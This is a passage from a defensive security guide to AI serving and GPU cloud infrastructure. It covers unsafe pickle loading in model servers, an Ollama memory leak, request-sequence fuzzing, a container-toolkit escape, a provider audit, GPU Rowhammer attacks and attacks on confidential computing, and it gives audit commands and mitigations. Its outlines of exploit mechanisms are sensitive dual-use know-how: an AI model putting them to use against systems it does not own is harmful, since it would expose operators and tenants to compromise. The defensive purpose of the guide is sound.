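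A flaw in one model server is a good reason to check the others. A vulnerability scanner that compares version numbers with a list of CVEs can't find a copied flaw that has no CVE of its own. Even a listed flaw can be hard to rank. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) reports two severity scores for the Llama Stack flaw, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10.

Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets on the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to working model servers. Many other kinds of software use ZeroMQ, and an open socket doesn't necessarily accept pickles, so the number of vulnerable servers is unknown. Anyone can check Oligo's main evidence, the copied code, in the projects' public repositories.

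The same mistake appears in several other projects. OSV's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025) describes it in vLLM's connection to Mooncake, a system for moving cached results between machines. vLLM's developers fixed it in version 0.8.5. OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) reports it in KTransformers up to version 0.5.3. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26220* (2026) describes it in LightLLM, which received its pickles through WebSocket, a different messaging protocol, so a search for ZeroMQ alone would have missed it.

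SGLang has had this problem repeatedly. Orca Security's *SGLang LLM Framework RCE Vulnerabilities* describes two more sockets that accepted pickles from any network. Version 0.5.9, the latest at the time, did not fix them. In July 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* described another case, in a backup feature for models spread over several accelerators.

Many of these flaws are in features that divide a model's work among machines or processes, such as disaggregated serving, in which some machines process the prompts and others generate the answers. The two flaws Orca describes affect only servers where the operator has turned on disaggregated serving or a feature for generating images and other media. An operator who turns on a feature like this should repeat the port tests, even if the server passed them before.

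LMDeploy's flaw was also in disaggregated serving, but closing the internal port to incoming connections might not have stopped an attack. According to HOL, a caller could use an unauthenticated web route to choose which machine the server connected to. The server would then open the connection itself and unpickle what it received. LMDeploy's developers fixed this in version 0.16.0. On older versions, operators can block the route at a proxy and limit outgoing connections.

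### The LMCache flaw

LMCache speeds up model servers by storing the results a model has already computed for a piece of text, so that the model doesn't have to process the same text again. It can run inside a vLLM process or as a separate server that several workers share. On 7 October 2026 the software security company JFrog disclosed a flaw in the separate server, CVE-2026-105192, and rated its severity 9.8 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) explains how several of the developers' decisions combined:

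- The server listened only on its own machine by default, but LMCache's example configuration for Kubernetes made it listen on every network.
- Its ZeroMQ socket required no authentication.
- One type of message contained a pickle, which the server decoded before it checked what type of message it had received.
- In the official container images, the server ran as root, the account with full rights inside the container.

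A single message from another machine could therefore run code as root. The flaw had been in LMCache since version 0.3.9, released in October 2025, and had no fix on the day it was disclosed.

OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) lists version 0.5.6 as the fix in a record dated 16 October. According to OffSeq, the new version uses MessagePack with a fixed list of allowed types, its example configurations listen only on the local machine, and its containers no longer run as root. Part of OffSeq's page is machine-generated, so these details are worth checking against LMCache's release notes.

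LMCache already used MessagePack for its messages, but one of the types it accepted was a container for a pickle, so changing the message format alone would not necessarily have been enough. Version 0.5.6 also changed the message structure, so operators should plan to upgrade the cache server and its workers together.

An upgrade doesn't correct a configuration file copied from the old example, so the operator has to check the address in it separately. The port, usually 5555, still needs protection because OffSeq doesn't list authentication among the changes. One GitHub user has reported that strangers can read other tenants' cached data, but LMCache's developers had not confirmed this when The Hacker News published its article.

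JFrog's advisory doesn't explain how to tell whether someone has already attacked a server. If untrusted machines could reach the port, the operator should treat the server as compromised.

### How a false size in a model file leaked memory

Files that contain only numbers and descriptions can't run code the way a pickle can, but the program that reads them may still have bugs. For example, the Ollama flaw CVE-2026-7482 involves GGUF, a common format for model weights that records each tensor's shape before its numbers.

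Ollama can convert the numbers in an uploaded file to a different precision. It calculated how many numbers to read by multiplying the dimensions declared in the file, without checking whether the file contained that many. If a file declared a tensor of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers at two bytes each but contained only 2 kilobytes of data, Ollama would read 2,000 kilobytes, and the other 1,998 would come from whatever the program had stored next to the file's data in memory. Ollama then saved everything as a new model, which an attacker could tell it to upload to another server.

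Ollama is written in Go, which normally stops a program that tries to read past the end of its data. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) explains that the conversion code used Go's `unsafe` package, which bypasses this protection. Use of a memory-safe language is therefore weaker evidence that a program is safe when its code bypasses the language's protections.

In Cyera's demonstration, three people were using the server, and the leaked memory contained users' prompts, the standing instructions of other models and the server's environment variables. If a team uses Ollama with a coding assistant, the leak could also include source code and the output of the assistant's tools. An attacker can't choose exactly what lies next to the file's data, but can repeat the attack.

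The flaw affects Ollama versions before 0.17.1, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026). The corrected version compares the declared number of values with the actual size before converting anything. Upgrading is urgent for any server that outsiders can reach, but it can't undo an earlier leak, so the owner should also replace the keys in the server's environment. A direct installation of Ollama doesn't listen on every network by default, although Cyera describes Ollama as doing so.

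Ollama's developers could fix this flaw with a size check, without changing the file format. Python's developers can't fix pickle in the same way, because pickle relies on function calls to rebuild many ordinary objects.

### Faults that valid requests can cause

Some faults need neither a malicious file nor access to an internal socket. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes GRIEF, a program used to look for faults that an ordinary customer could cause with documented requests. GRIEF is a fuzzer, a program that tries many varied inputs to find ones that make software fail.

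GRIEF is a fuzzer that changes a timed sequence of requests, whereas most fuzzers change one input at a time. It uses sequences because a model server processes many requests together and reuses stored results between them. GRIEF shifts requests in time, cancels some, and joins parts of different sequences. It monitors response times, memory use and the cache to select which sequences to develop further.

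Detecting a wrong answer is harder than detecting a crash, since a language model may answer the same prompt differently when two words are almost equally likely. GRIEF replays a suspicious sequence and finds the first token (a word or part of a word) that has changed. It then compares the log-probabilities L that the replay assigned to the two tokens:

Δ = L(new token) − L(original token)

GRIEF treats the change as harmless if the original token is among the most likely candidates and Δ is below a set limit. For example, probabilities of 48 and 46 per cent give a Δ of 0.04. If the new token has a probability of 90 per cent and the original 0.1 per cent, Δ is 6.8, which suggests that something disturbed the original calculation.

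The researchers ran GRIEF on vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each, using a small model with half a billion parameters. They tested versions 0.18.0 and 0.19.0 of vLLM and version 0.5.10.post1 of SGLang.

| Type of fault | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request corrupts another's data or answer | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| One request severely slows others | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The server crashes or stops responding | 1 | 1 | 1 |

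Zhao and colleagues report 15 faults in total, though their breakdown adds up to 13. The developers confirmed ten, and two have received CVEs.

One of the corruption faults made a model give wrong answers to simple arithmetic problems. The correct answer to a question about baby clothes was 87, but when an interfering request was present, the model left 24 items out of the final sum and answered 63. The result was the same in ten trials. The answer was fluent and the server reported no error, so a user would have had little reason to doubt it. The wrong answers the researchers recorded stayed the same when they changed the text of the interfering request, so the attacker could disrupt other people's answers but not choose what they said. The tests didn't show the attacker reading anyone's prompts.

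In a test of a vLLM fault, eight clients normally received the first token of an answer after about 12 milliseconds. Another client then repeatedly sent one unusual but valid request. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token, with a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The server recovered once the repeated requests stopped.

The SGLang crash needed a more complex sequence of 53 events, but GRIEF found it in about two minutes. The crash affected servers that use LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a model. SGLang briefly kept answering other requests before it crashed, so the log contained little evidence of the cause.

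These are serious faults, but the experiments took place on the researchers' own servers, and the attacker could not choose a particular victim. The harm these faults could do elsewhere depends on the limits the operator sets and on whether unrelated customers share a server. Eight hours of testing also can't show that the remaining code is sound.

Authentication doesn't prevent such attacks, because the attacker may be a paying customer. A gateway can limit the work each request can demand, for example by capping the number of alternative answers. Operators should also monitor each customer's time to first token, and regularly send the busy server a few questions with known answers. If it gets several wrong but answers the same questions correctly when it has no other requests to process, that suggests this kind of fault.

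### Remedies and their limits

The following command finds many of the risky functions and settings in a directory of code and configuration files:

```
grep -rnE 'recv_pyobj|pickle\.loads?|weights_only=False|trust[-_]remote[-_]code' DIRECTORY
```

A match isn't necessarily a flaw, since a program may safely load a pickle that only it can write. An empty result doesn't prove safety either, because libraries can load pickles through functions with other names. The search should include installed Python packages as well as the company's own code. Once the operator knows what the programs load, the remedies are best applied in this order.

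1. Use formats that contain only weights. Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, stores a description of each tensor followed by its numbers, and has no instruction for calling a function. vLLM prefers safetensors but by default falls back to PyTorch's older files if a repository has nothing else. With `--load-format safetensors`, it stops with an error instead. The main cost is converting old models. A program that reads safetensors can still contain a memory error like Ollama's, and the format can't reveal whether someone has trained the model to behave badly. Training checkpoints also often include other objects that safetensors can't store, so some pickles will probably remain.

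2. Keep PyTorch's safer loading default. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's `torch.load` function allows only a short list of approved functions when it reads a pickle. Earlier versions offered this as an option, `weights_only=True`, but a malicious file could bypass it and run code through the flaw CVE-2025-32434. Version 2.10 fixed another flaw, CVE-2026-24747, which allowed a file to corrupt memory despite the restriction. Operators therefore need a current version as well as the right setting. The most common failure begins when an old file stops loading and someone sets `weights_only=False` to get it working. The environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` can do the same for a whole program. The restriction also doesn't apply when a program uses pickle directly, as ZenML did.

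3. Refuse code from model repositories. Leave `trust_remote_code` off and remove it from start-up scripts where the model no longer needs it. Some new models will then fail to load until the server's developers add support for them. If the company can't wait, someone should review the repository's code, copy it to an internal repository and fix the exact version that the server uses. Each update then needs another review. The setting can also fail. Before version 0.11.1, vLLM could run repository code with the option off, because of a flaw in how it read one type of model configuration (CVE-2025-66448).

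4. Authenticate internal sockets. NVIDIA's fix for TensorRT-LLM uses an HMAC, a code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver has to check the code before it unpickles the message. An intruder who controls one worker can still use its key to attack the others, so developers should replace pickle where they can. Operators usually can't add an HMAC to someone else's software. They can upgrade it, bind its sockets to a private network and allow only the machines that need to connect, though any of those machines could still attack the rest. Some programs also ignore the configured address, as PyTorch did in the vLLM case described earlier. According to OSV, PyTorch's developers considered this behaviour intentional, and vLLM's developers had to work around it. Operators should therefore test the connection as well.

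5. Run the server without root rights. In Kubernetes, the setting `runAsNonRoot: true` prevents a container from starting as root. To check a running container, use `id -u` inside it; the answer 0 means root. The server may fail with a "permission denied" error at first, usually because the new account can't read the model files or write to the cache. Granting access to those directories solves this without restoring root. The limit of this remedy is that malicious code can still read everything the server itself needs, including prompts, weights and API keys.

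6. Load unknown models in isolation. Use a temporary virtual machine with no credentials, no shared storage and no network access after the download. Convert the model to safetensors there, copy out only the converted weights and a configuration file that someone has read, and delete the machine. The conversion doesn't need a GPU, so the cost is mostly memory, disk space and staff time. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A container is a weaker choice than a virtual machine because it shares the host's kernel. If the conversion fails without a network connection, the model may simply need another file, but the operator should find out which one before allowing the connection.

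## Separating customers and workloads on shared GPU servers

Companies that rent out GPUs have to isolate every customer, not just unknown models, because customers run their own programs and choose their own container images. Teams within one company may also need protection from each other, for example if only one is allowed to see medical records.

### Levels of isolation

A Kubernetes namespace separates the names and permissions of different teams, but their programs still run in containers, often on the same machine and so on the same kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor divides the physical server among the virtual machines. A customer who rents a whole server doesn't share its processors or memory with anyone during the rental.

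| Isolation | What tenants still share | Cost | What one failure can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namespace | Kubernetes' control components, machines, kernel, often GPUs | Staff time to write and test the rules | Every tenant in the cluster, if the fault is in a control component |
| Container | Kernel, GPU driver, container toolkit | Very little | Every container on the machine, and the machine's own credentials |
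| Virtual machine with its own GPUs | Hypervisor and physical server | Some memory and processor time, more setup work, GPUs that others can't borrow when idle | The other virtual machines on the server |
| Whole server | Network, storage and management systems | The full rental price, busy or not | Whatever the shared network and storage let the tenant reach |

Suppose four customers need two GPUs each. At $3 per GPU-hour, they can share one eight-GPU server for $576 a day, separated by either containers or virtual machines. Giving each customer a whole server costs $2,304 a day and leaves three quarters of the GPUs idle. Virtual machines cost little more than containers in this case, so a provider has few good reasons to separate unrelated customers with containers alone.

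### The flaw in NVIDIA's container toolkit

NVIDIA's container toolkit runs hooks on the host, and the one that makes the right CUDA libraries available to a container had a flaw (CVE-2025-23266) that let a container image take over the machine. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains how the company's researchers found it.

Whoever builds an image can set environment variables for the programs in it. The hook, which ran as root on the host, also received these variables. One of them, LD_PRELOAD, makes a Linux program load extra code when it starts. Because the hook worked from the container's own directory, the image could supply this code too. The code then ran as root on the host before the container started. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) gives the same cause, a lack of restrictions on the variables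 that reached the hook.

Banning root accounts inside containers would not have helped, because the hook ran outside the container. A firewall would not have helped either. Wiz advises operators to first patch machines that run images from strangers or public collections, whether or not those machines are exposed to the internet.

Wiz reported the flaw at a hacking contest in Berlin on 17 May 2025. NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July, with a severity of 9.0 out of 10. CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025) reprints the bulletin, which gives these versions:

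| Product | Affected | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Container Toolkit | Up to 1.17.7; before 1.17.5, only in CDI mode, a newer way of describing devices to containers | 1.17.8 |
| GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes | Up to 25.3.0; before 25.3.0, only in CDI mode | 25.3.1 |

Wiz lists GPU Operator 25.3.1 as affected, but NVIDIA's bulletin lists it as the fixed version. The same releases also fixed CVE-2025-23267, a flaw in another hook that could let a container image alter data or disrupt the host.

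`nvidia-ctk --version` displays the toolkit's version. On Kubernetes, the GPU Operator usually installs its own copy under /usr/local/nvidia/toolkit, so administrators should check that copy as well as any on the host's normal path. SemiAnalysis' cmax tool can test the behaviour directly with `cmax run nct-cve-2025-23266 --audit`, which starts an image that leaves a harmless marker if the hook loads the image's code. The test performs a real container escape, so nobody should run it on a rented machine without the provider's permission.

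Administrators who can't upgrade immediately can turn the hook off. In the toolkit's older "legacy" mode, they do this by setting `disable-cuda-compat-lib-hook = true` in the `[features]` section of `/etc/nvidia-container-toolkit/config.toml`. The GPU Operator has an equivalent option. Containers that need a newer CUDA version than the host's driver normally supports may then fail to start, so this is best treated as a temporary measure.

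EGI SVG's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit vulnerability* (2025), an advisory for a European network of research computing centres, gave sites one week to install the fix, apply the workaround or remove the toolkit.

### An audit of GPU providers

SemiAnalysis found machines that still had the toolkit flaw a year later, in an audit from April to July 2026. Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 providers extensively and checked many other providers that rent out single machines less thoroughly. They mostly compared software versions with published minimum versions and looked for configuration mistakes. When a fault seemed to let one customer reach another, they demonstrated it between two of their own accounts. They reported every finding to the provider and allowed 90 days for a fix. None of the deadlines had passed when they published their article in August.

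SemiAnalysis sells research and rates these same providers, and it published the article as a preview of its next ratings, so it gains from findings that make its tests look necessary. The providers also knew who was testing. One said a protection was missing because it had rushed to hand over a cluster that wasn't ready for customers. That provider's ordinary customers might have received a safer machine, while other providers might have prepared their machines more carefully for SemiAnalysis than they would for an ordinary customer.

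The audit is good evidence that certain mistakes exist in commercial services, because SemiAnalysis could show each provider how to reproduce them. It is much weaker evidence of how common they are. Two of the cases show how a small mistake can expose many customers.

#### Shared Kubernetes control components

One provider used vCluster, open-source software that gives each tenant what looks like a separate Kubernetes cluster. vCluster can give tenants private machines or let them share machines. According to its documentation, providers should use private machines for this purpose, but this provider had chosen shared machines and shared control components.

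The testers could see the names of other tenants' namespaces and details of the physical machines. This didn't give them anyone's data, but it told them that strangers were using the same cluster. They looked further and found three more problems:

- Software across the cluster, including NVIDIA's GPU Operator, was more than two years out of date.
- The cluster didn't properly enforce a rule to block traffic between tenants by default.
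- The kubelet, the agent through which Kubernetes starts and controls containers on a machine, had a public internet address on every machine.

Together, these faults gave attackers three separate ways to steal another tenant's credentials and run code in its containers. The testers built one of these attacks in an afternoon. They used it to run code from their first account in a second account, which the provider had given them for this purpose.

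Another tenant was a company that sold access to open models, including through the marketplace OpenRouter. Its customers had no contract with the provider and probably didn't know which machines their prompts went to. An intruder could have read those prompts or changed the answers. A changed answer could also let the intruder take over a developer's computer if a coding assistant runs commands from it without asking. Nanos and colleagues didn't try this on the company's service, so the harm to its customers is an inference from the test between their own accounts.

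The provider fixed the problem mainly by upgrading vCluster and following its recommendations, though the testers had to send several reminders. Either a separate set of control components for each tenant or separate machines would have made the other mistakes much less serious.

#### A monitoring key for every tenant

Another provider gave customers a dashboard made with Grafana, a program that charts data from other systems. The testers had rented four machines, but their dashboard also showed someone else's machine. The provider corrected the display after the testers reported it.

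The Grafana dashboard took its data from Prometheus, a program that collects measurements from servers. The testers found that their dashboard's Prometheus key gave access to every tenant's measurements and logs. Grafana hid the other tenants' data, but anyone who took the key could read it by sending requests to Prometheus directly.

The tenants included banks, telecommunications companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. Their data showed how busy each GPU was, how much they stored in each directory, what they called their projects, and how many requests their model servers received. It also covered the customers of companies that resold the provider's machines. Most of this is less sensitive than prompts or model weights, but a competitor can use names and activity levels to infer what a company is working on, and an attacker can use them to choose a target.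 The testers could see administration pages on other tenants' servers that may have had a known flaw, but they didn't test for it.

Prometheus has no built-in way to limit a user to one tenant's data, so the provider has to run a separate copy for each tenant or put a proxy in front that restricts every query. An operator can test this separation by using a tenant's key to request `/api/v1/label/namespace/values` directly from the Prometheus address. The reply should list only that tenant's namespaces. Checking the dashboard is not enough, because in this case it would have looked correct after the first repair.

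#### Where a virtual machine contained an escape

At several providers, the testers used the toolkit flaw to escape their container and become root on its host. The host was a virtual machine assigned only to them, so the escape exposed no other customers.

The testers didn't attack the virtual machine, so this result doesn't measure how strong that barrier was. Nanos and colleagues still consider it risky to separate customers on shared hardware with virtual machines alone, though less risky than with containers alone. Their general rule is that no single mistake should expose another customer. By that standard, a provider that uses virtual machines also needs separate networks and storage permissions for each customer.

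### Kubernetes settings and a test for each

Companies that share a cluster among their own teams can reduce the risk with three settings. The examples use a team whose namespace is `team-a`.

1. Deny traffic by default. Pods, the groups of containers that Kubernetes starts together, can normally connect to any other pod in the cluster. The following policy blocks all connections to and from the pods in one namespace:

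```
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: default-deny
  namespace: team-a
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: ["Ingress", "Egress"]
```

The team then needs further policies to allow the connections it uses, such as those from the gateway to the model server. Name lookups will probably fail first, because the blocking policy also covers DNS. Listing the right connections can take a day or more per team.

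Kubernetes accepts this policy even if the cluster's network software can't enforce it, so a test is essential. Create an empty namespace called `nettest` with no policies of its own, and try to reach a model server in `team-a` from there:

```
kubectl -n nettest run probe --rm -it --restart=Never \
  --image=busybox:1.36 -- wget -qO- -T 5 http://POD_ADDRESS:8000/health
```

The request should succeed before the policy exists and time out afterwards. If it still succeeds, the network software may not enforce the policy, or another policy may allow the connection. Kubernetes adds policies together, so anyone allowed to create one in `team-a` can open the namespace again. An administrator can check whether a user has this right with `kubectl auth can-i create networkpolicies -n team-a --as=USER`.

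2. Reject privileged pods. A privileged container has almost the same power as root on the host, and a pod that mounts the host's directories can often gain it. An admission policy, which Hugging Face lacked at the time of its July 2026 breach, is a rule that Kubernetes applies before it accepts a pod. This command turns on a built-in one:

```
kubectl label namespace team-a pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce=baseline
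```

To test it, ask for a privileged pod without actually starting one:

```
kubectl -n team-a run probe --image=busybox:1.36 --privileged --dry-run=server
```

The reply should be an error containing "violates PodSecurity". The operator should test from a team member's account, since the cluster may exempt administrators. The rule applies only to new pods, so the operator also has to look for privileged pods that are already running. Ordinary GPU jobs don't need these rights, but the GPU Operator and some storage and monitoring tools do. Those tools belong in a separate namespace that no tenant can use. Exempting a team's whole namespace to get one tool working removes the protection from everything in it.

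This policy would not have stopped an attack that used the toolkit flaw, because the malicious image needed no special privileges and the policy doesn't check the variables inside an image.

3. Keep node agents private. The kubelet usually listens on port 10250. Its configuration should contain `authentication.anonymous.enabled: false`, `authorization.mode: Webhook` and `readOnlyPort: 0`, and a firewall should allow only the control components and monitoring servers to connect. Send this request from outside the company, and then from a tenant's pod:

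```
curl -k -m 5 https://NODE_ADDRESS:10250/pods
```

A request from outside should fail to connect. A request from the pod should either fail to connect or return code 401. If either returns a list of pods, the kubelet accepts unauthenticated requests. The settings matter even where the default-deny policy works, because Kubernetes always allows traffic between a pod and the machine it runs on. If administrators suddenly can't read logs or open a shell in a container, an overly strict firewall rule has probably blocked the control components from reaching the kubelet.

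These settings make a shared cluster safer for colleagues but are not enough for customers who might attack each other, since every container on a machine still depends on the same kernel, driver and toolkit.

### Dividing a single GPU

Several programs can share one GPU by taking turns, which is called time-slicing. While a program waits, its data may stay in the GPU's memory, and the driver is supposed to stop other programs from reading it. On some data-centre GPUs, NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) instead divides the memory and processors into fixed parts. Each tenant gets one part and cannot use idle capacity in the others.

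The attacks that Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) present in *GPUHammer* require different tenants' data to be in the same memory bank, a block of rows that share circuits. They explain that MIG prevents this by assigning different memory channels to different tenants.

MIG separates workloads only on the GPU. Two containers using different parts of a GPU still share the host's kernel and the container toolkit, and the toolkit flaw would have exposed both containers.

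### Attacks on GPU memory

Memory chips store bits as electrical charges in rows of cells. The charges leak, so the chip has to refresh them many times a second. If a program activates one row thousands of times between refreshes, cells in neighbouring rows can lose enough charge to change value. This effect is called Rowhammer. Researchers have used it against ordinary computer memory for more than a decade, and in 2025 Lin and colleagues at the University of Toronto were the first to use it on a separate graphics card.

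The researchers attacked an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud providers also rent out. Its GDDR6 memory tracks rows that a program activates unusually often and refreshes their neighbours, but it can track only 16 rows per bank, and the attack used more. The attack changed eight bits across the four banks tested, and the most sensitive bit took about 12,300 activations to change.

Changing a single bit can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number, part of which is an exponent that sets the number's scale. Changing the highest bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768. In the experiment, one such change reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 80 per cent to 0.02 per cent. The attacker and victim took turns on the same GPU, and the attack depended on a memory manager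 that quickly reassigned the attacker's freed memory to the victim.

Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) then showed in *GPUBreach* that the consequences could be much worse than a broken model. They changed bits in the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each program can use. An ordinary program could then read and alter all of the GPU's memory, including other users' secret keys and model weights. It could also gain root access to the host by corrupting data that the host's GPU driver trusted. So even a customer with sole use of a GPU could use it to attack the provider's machine.

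#### Whether error correction is on

Error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits with the data so memory can repair small errors, would have prevented both of these attacks. But on GDDR6 cards such as the A6000, ECC is optional and usually off by default. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off.

Performance is the likely reason. In the GPUHammer tests, ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent and used about 6.5 per cent of the memory. Data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100 use HBM, a different kind of memory with error correction inside the chips. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that Hopper and Blackwell cards that support this kind of correction turn it on automatically.

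#### An attack that gets past error correction

In August 2026 the Toronto group published a stronger attack, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). It activates the rows next to the target much more often than the decoy rows that divert the memory's defence. The researchers also found that this defence acts less often than earlier researchers had assumed. On an A6000 with ECC off, GPUThor changed thousands of times as many bits as the group's earlier attacks, and about 150 times as many as GDDRHammer, a 2026 attack by other researchers.

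| Attack | Changed bits per gigabyte on an A6000, ECC off | Most serious result | Does ECC stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Ruined model accuracy | Yes |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Root on the host | Yes |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | Root on the host with ECC on | No |

The A6000's ECC appears to work on blocks of 16 bytes. It can correct one wrong bit in a block and detect two. If three bits are wrong, it may change the block to another wrong value and report no error. Lin and colleagues found 387 blocks with two changed bits and two blocks with three on the four kinds of card they tested.

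Two wrong bits are enough to stop the GPU. With ECC on, the attack crashed the A6000 about once an hour. If each recovery takes 18 minutes, the attack causes about 5.5 hours of downtime a day. NVIDIA's A100 and H100 data-centre GPUs are more resilient because, according to NVIDIA, they can limit the effect of such an error on other programs.

Becoming root took more preparation. The researchers spent about four days finding suitable bits on the A6000, after which the attack itself took less than two minutes. With a three-bit error, it worked even when the host's IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can use, was on. With a two-bit error, the GPU stops the program after about 10 milliseconds, and the demonstrated attack worked only with the IOMMU off.

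The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes root access on all four cards with ECC on, but the paper demonstrates this only on the A6000. The researchers rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that gave them no way to turn ECC on. They had the A6000 to themselves, so they didn't show one customer attacking another in this configuration. Root access on a shared host would still expose everyone on it.

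The attack changed no bits in the HBM, GDDR6X or newer GDDR6 cards that the group tested. Most large training clusters use HBM, so we have no demonstrated attack on them. The evidence is thin, however. GPU memory is soldered to the card, so researchers can't easily test many chips, according to the project's website, GPUHammer.

#### What an operator can do

No driver update can remove the weakness. According to OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, NVIDIA's August 2026 advice is to combine several measures. The GPUThor researchers planned to release their code on 15 November 2026, so operators of the affected cards should assume that attackers have it.

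1. Turn on ECC. `nvidia-smi --query-gpu=name,ecc.mode.current --format=csv` displays the current setting, and `nvidia-smi -e 1` turns ECC on after the next restart. An answer of "N/A" usually means that the card doesn't support it. Expect less free memory afterwards. A model that only just fitted on the card may fail to load, which can tempt someone to turn ECC off again.

2. Turn on the IOMMU and make sure it restricts the GPU. On a Linux host, `cat /sys/kernel/iommu_groups/*/type` should show "DMA" or "DMA-FQ" for the GPU's group. "Identity" means that the hardware is on but lets the device use all of the host's memory, a setting that some performance guides recommend.

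3. Watch for memory errors. A sudden rise in corrected errors, unexpected GPU resets or repeated replacement of faulty rows can be a sign of an attack, though a failing card looks similar. Moving the same jobs to another card helps to tell them apart. The corrected-error count is unreliable after a few thousand errors, and a three-bit error may leave no record, so the absence of alerts proves little.

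4. Don't let customers who don't trust each other share one of these cards. The cost is the idle time on each card. This measure protects customers' data on the GPU, but the host still needs the other three, since one customer's program can attack it alone.

### Confidential computing

All the arrangements so far require the customer to trust the provider, who controls the host. Confidential computing is meant to reduce the need for that trust. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's software can't read. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, including the H100 and B200, extend the protection to data on the GPU. Each GPU belongs to only one virtual machine at a time, which also prevents the Rowhammer attacks between tenants that GPUHammer describes.

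Attestation lets the customer check that the protection is on, using signed reports on the settings and firmware of the processor and GPU. Each request for a report contains a new random number, so the host can't answer with an old report. A service that the customer controls checks the reports before releasing the key that decrypts the model.

An operator can test this by starting the same virtual machine with the GPU's confidential mode off. The key service should refuse to release the key. If the model loads anyway, someone has probably stored an unencrypted copy on the disk or made the check optional.

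#### What the protection costs

Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that confidential computing reduced throughput on the H100 by 4 to 8 per cent. The loss shrank as the server handled more requests together and the inputs grew longer. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared runs on the same machine with the protection on and off. They found a loss of only 1 to 3 per cent on the newer B200, but 30 to 40 per cent with the standard settings of common model servers. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so an operator has reason to repeat the measurement before relying on the lower figure.

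The range is wide because calculations on the GPU run at full speed, while each operation that involves the host takes a little longer. This delay matters less when the server processes many requests at once. Encrypting traffic between GPUs adds a separate delay that depends on how much data they exchange. A model on one busy GPU may therefore hardly slow down, while a model spread over several GPUs could slow down much more.

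For a server that costs $576 a day, a loss of 1 to 3 per cent costs about $6 to $17 a day, and a loss of 30 to 40 per cent about $173 to $230. Some delays can also be missed if only throughput is measured. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study in which switching between models took longer with the protection on. A service that often loads different models should include switching time in its own test.

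#### Physical attacks

In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the processors' memory encryption. They placed a device made from cheap electronics between the processor and its DDR5 memory to record the traffic. The encryption always produces the same output for the same data at the same address, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover secret keys.

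The keys stolen from fully updated machines included some that sign attestation reports. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers could then defeat NVIDIA's GPU protection and run AI workloads without it. A customer who checked the reports would have received valid signatures even though the machine did not protect their workload. Two slightly earlier attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked on older DDR4 memory. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to release a mitigation for TEE.fail.

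This attack requires someone to open the server, so other customers can't carry it out over a network. Confidential computing therefore still helps against an intruder who takes over the host's software, or an administrator who works remotely. It is weaker against the provider, which has physical access to the machines. A customer with very valuable weights should ask who can enter the server room and whether anyone records what they do to the machines. The customer should not accept an attestation report in place of those answers.

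## Securing cluster networks, network cards and management controllers

A customer who rents whole servers still shares the provider's networks with other customers. Each server also contains small computers, in some of its network cards and on its motherboard, whose software stays in place after the customer leaves. A provider that gives customers full administrator rights on a server has to keep them out of these parts.

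### Why ordinary network separation misses the fabric

Accelerators on an InfiniBand fabric exchange results through network cards that can write directly into another machine's memory, which saves time because the operating system doesn't handle each message. The traffic therefore can't be blocked by a firewall on the server or a Kubernetes network policy.

Ethernet networks usually separate customers with VLANs, which divide one physical network into several by adding a number to each packet. InfiniBand instead uses a central program, the subnet manager, which finds every device, gives it an address and sets which devices may communicate. The cards and switches enforce those rules in hardware. A provider can therefore separate customers correctly on its Ethernet network and still leave its InfiniBand network open. In the SemiAnalysis audit, Nanos and colleagues found mistakes on both kinds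 of network.

### What each key guards

NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand* describes InfiniBand's keys as access tokens, numbers that a packet must contain for a device to accept it. The keys don't encrypt anything. Three of them matter most for separating tenants.

| Key | Action it guards |
|---|---|
| Partition key (P_Key) | Sending ordinary traffic from one machine to another |
| Management key (M_Key) | Changing a device's fabric settings and, at the stricter levels, reading them |
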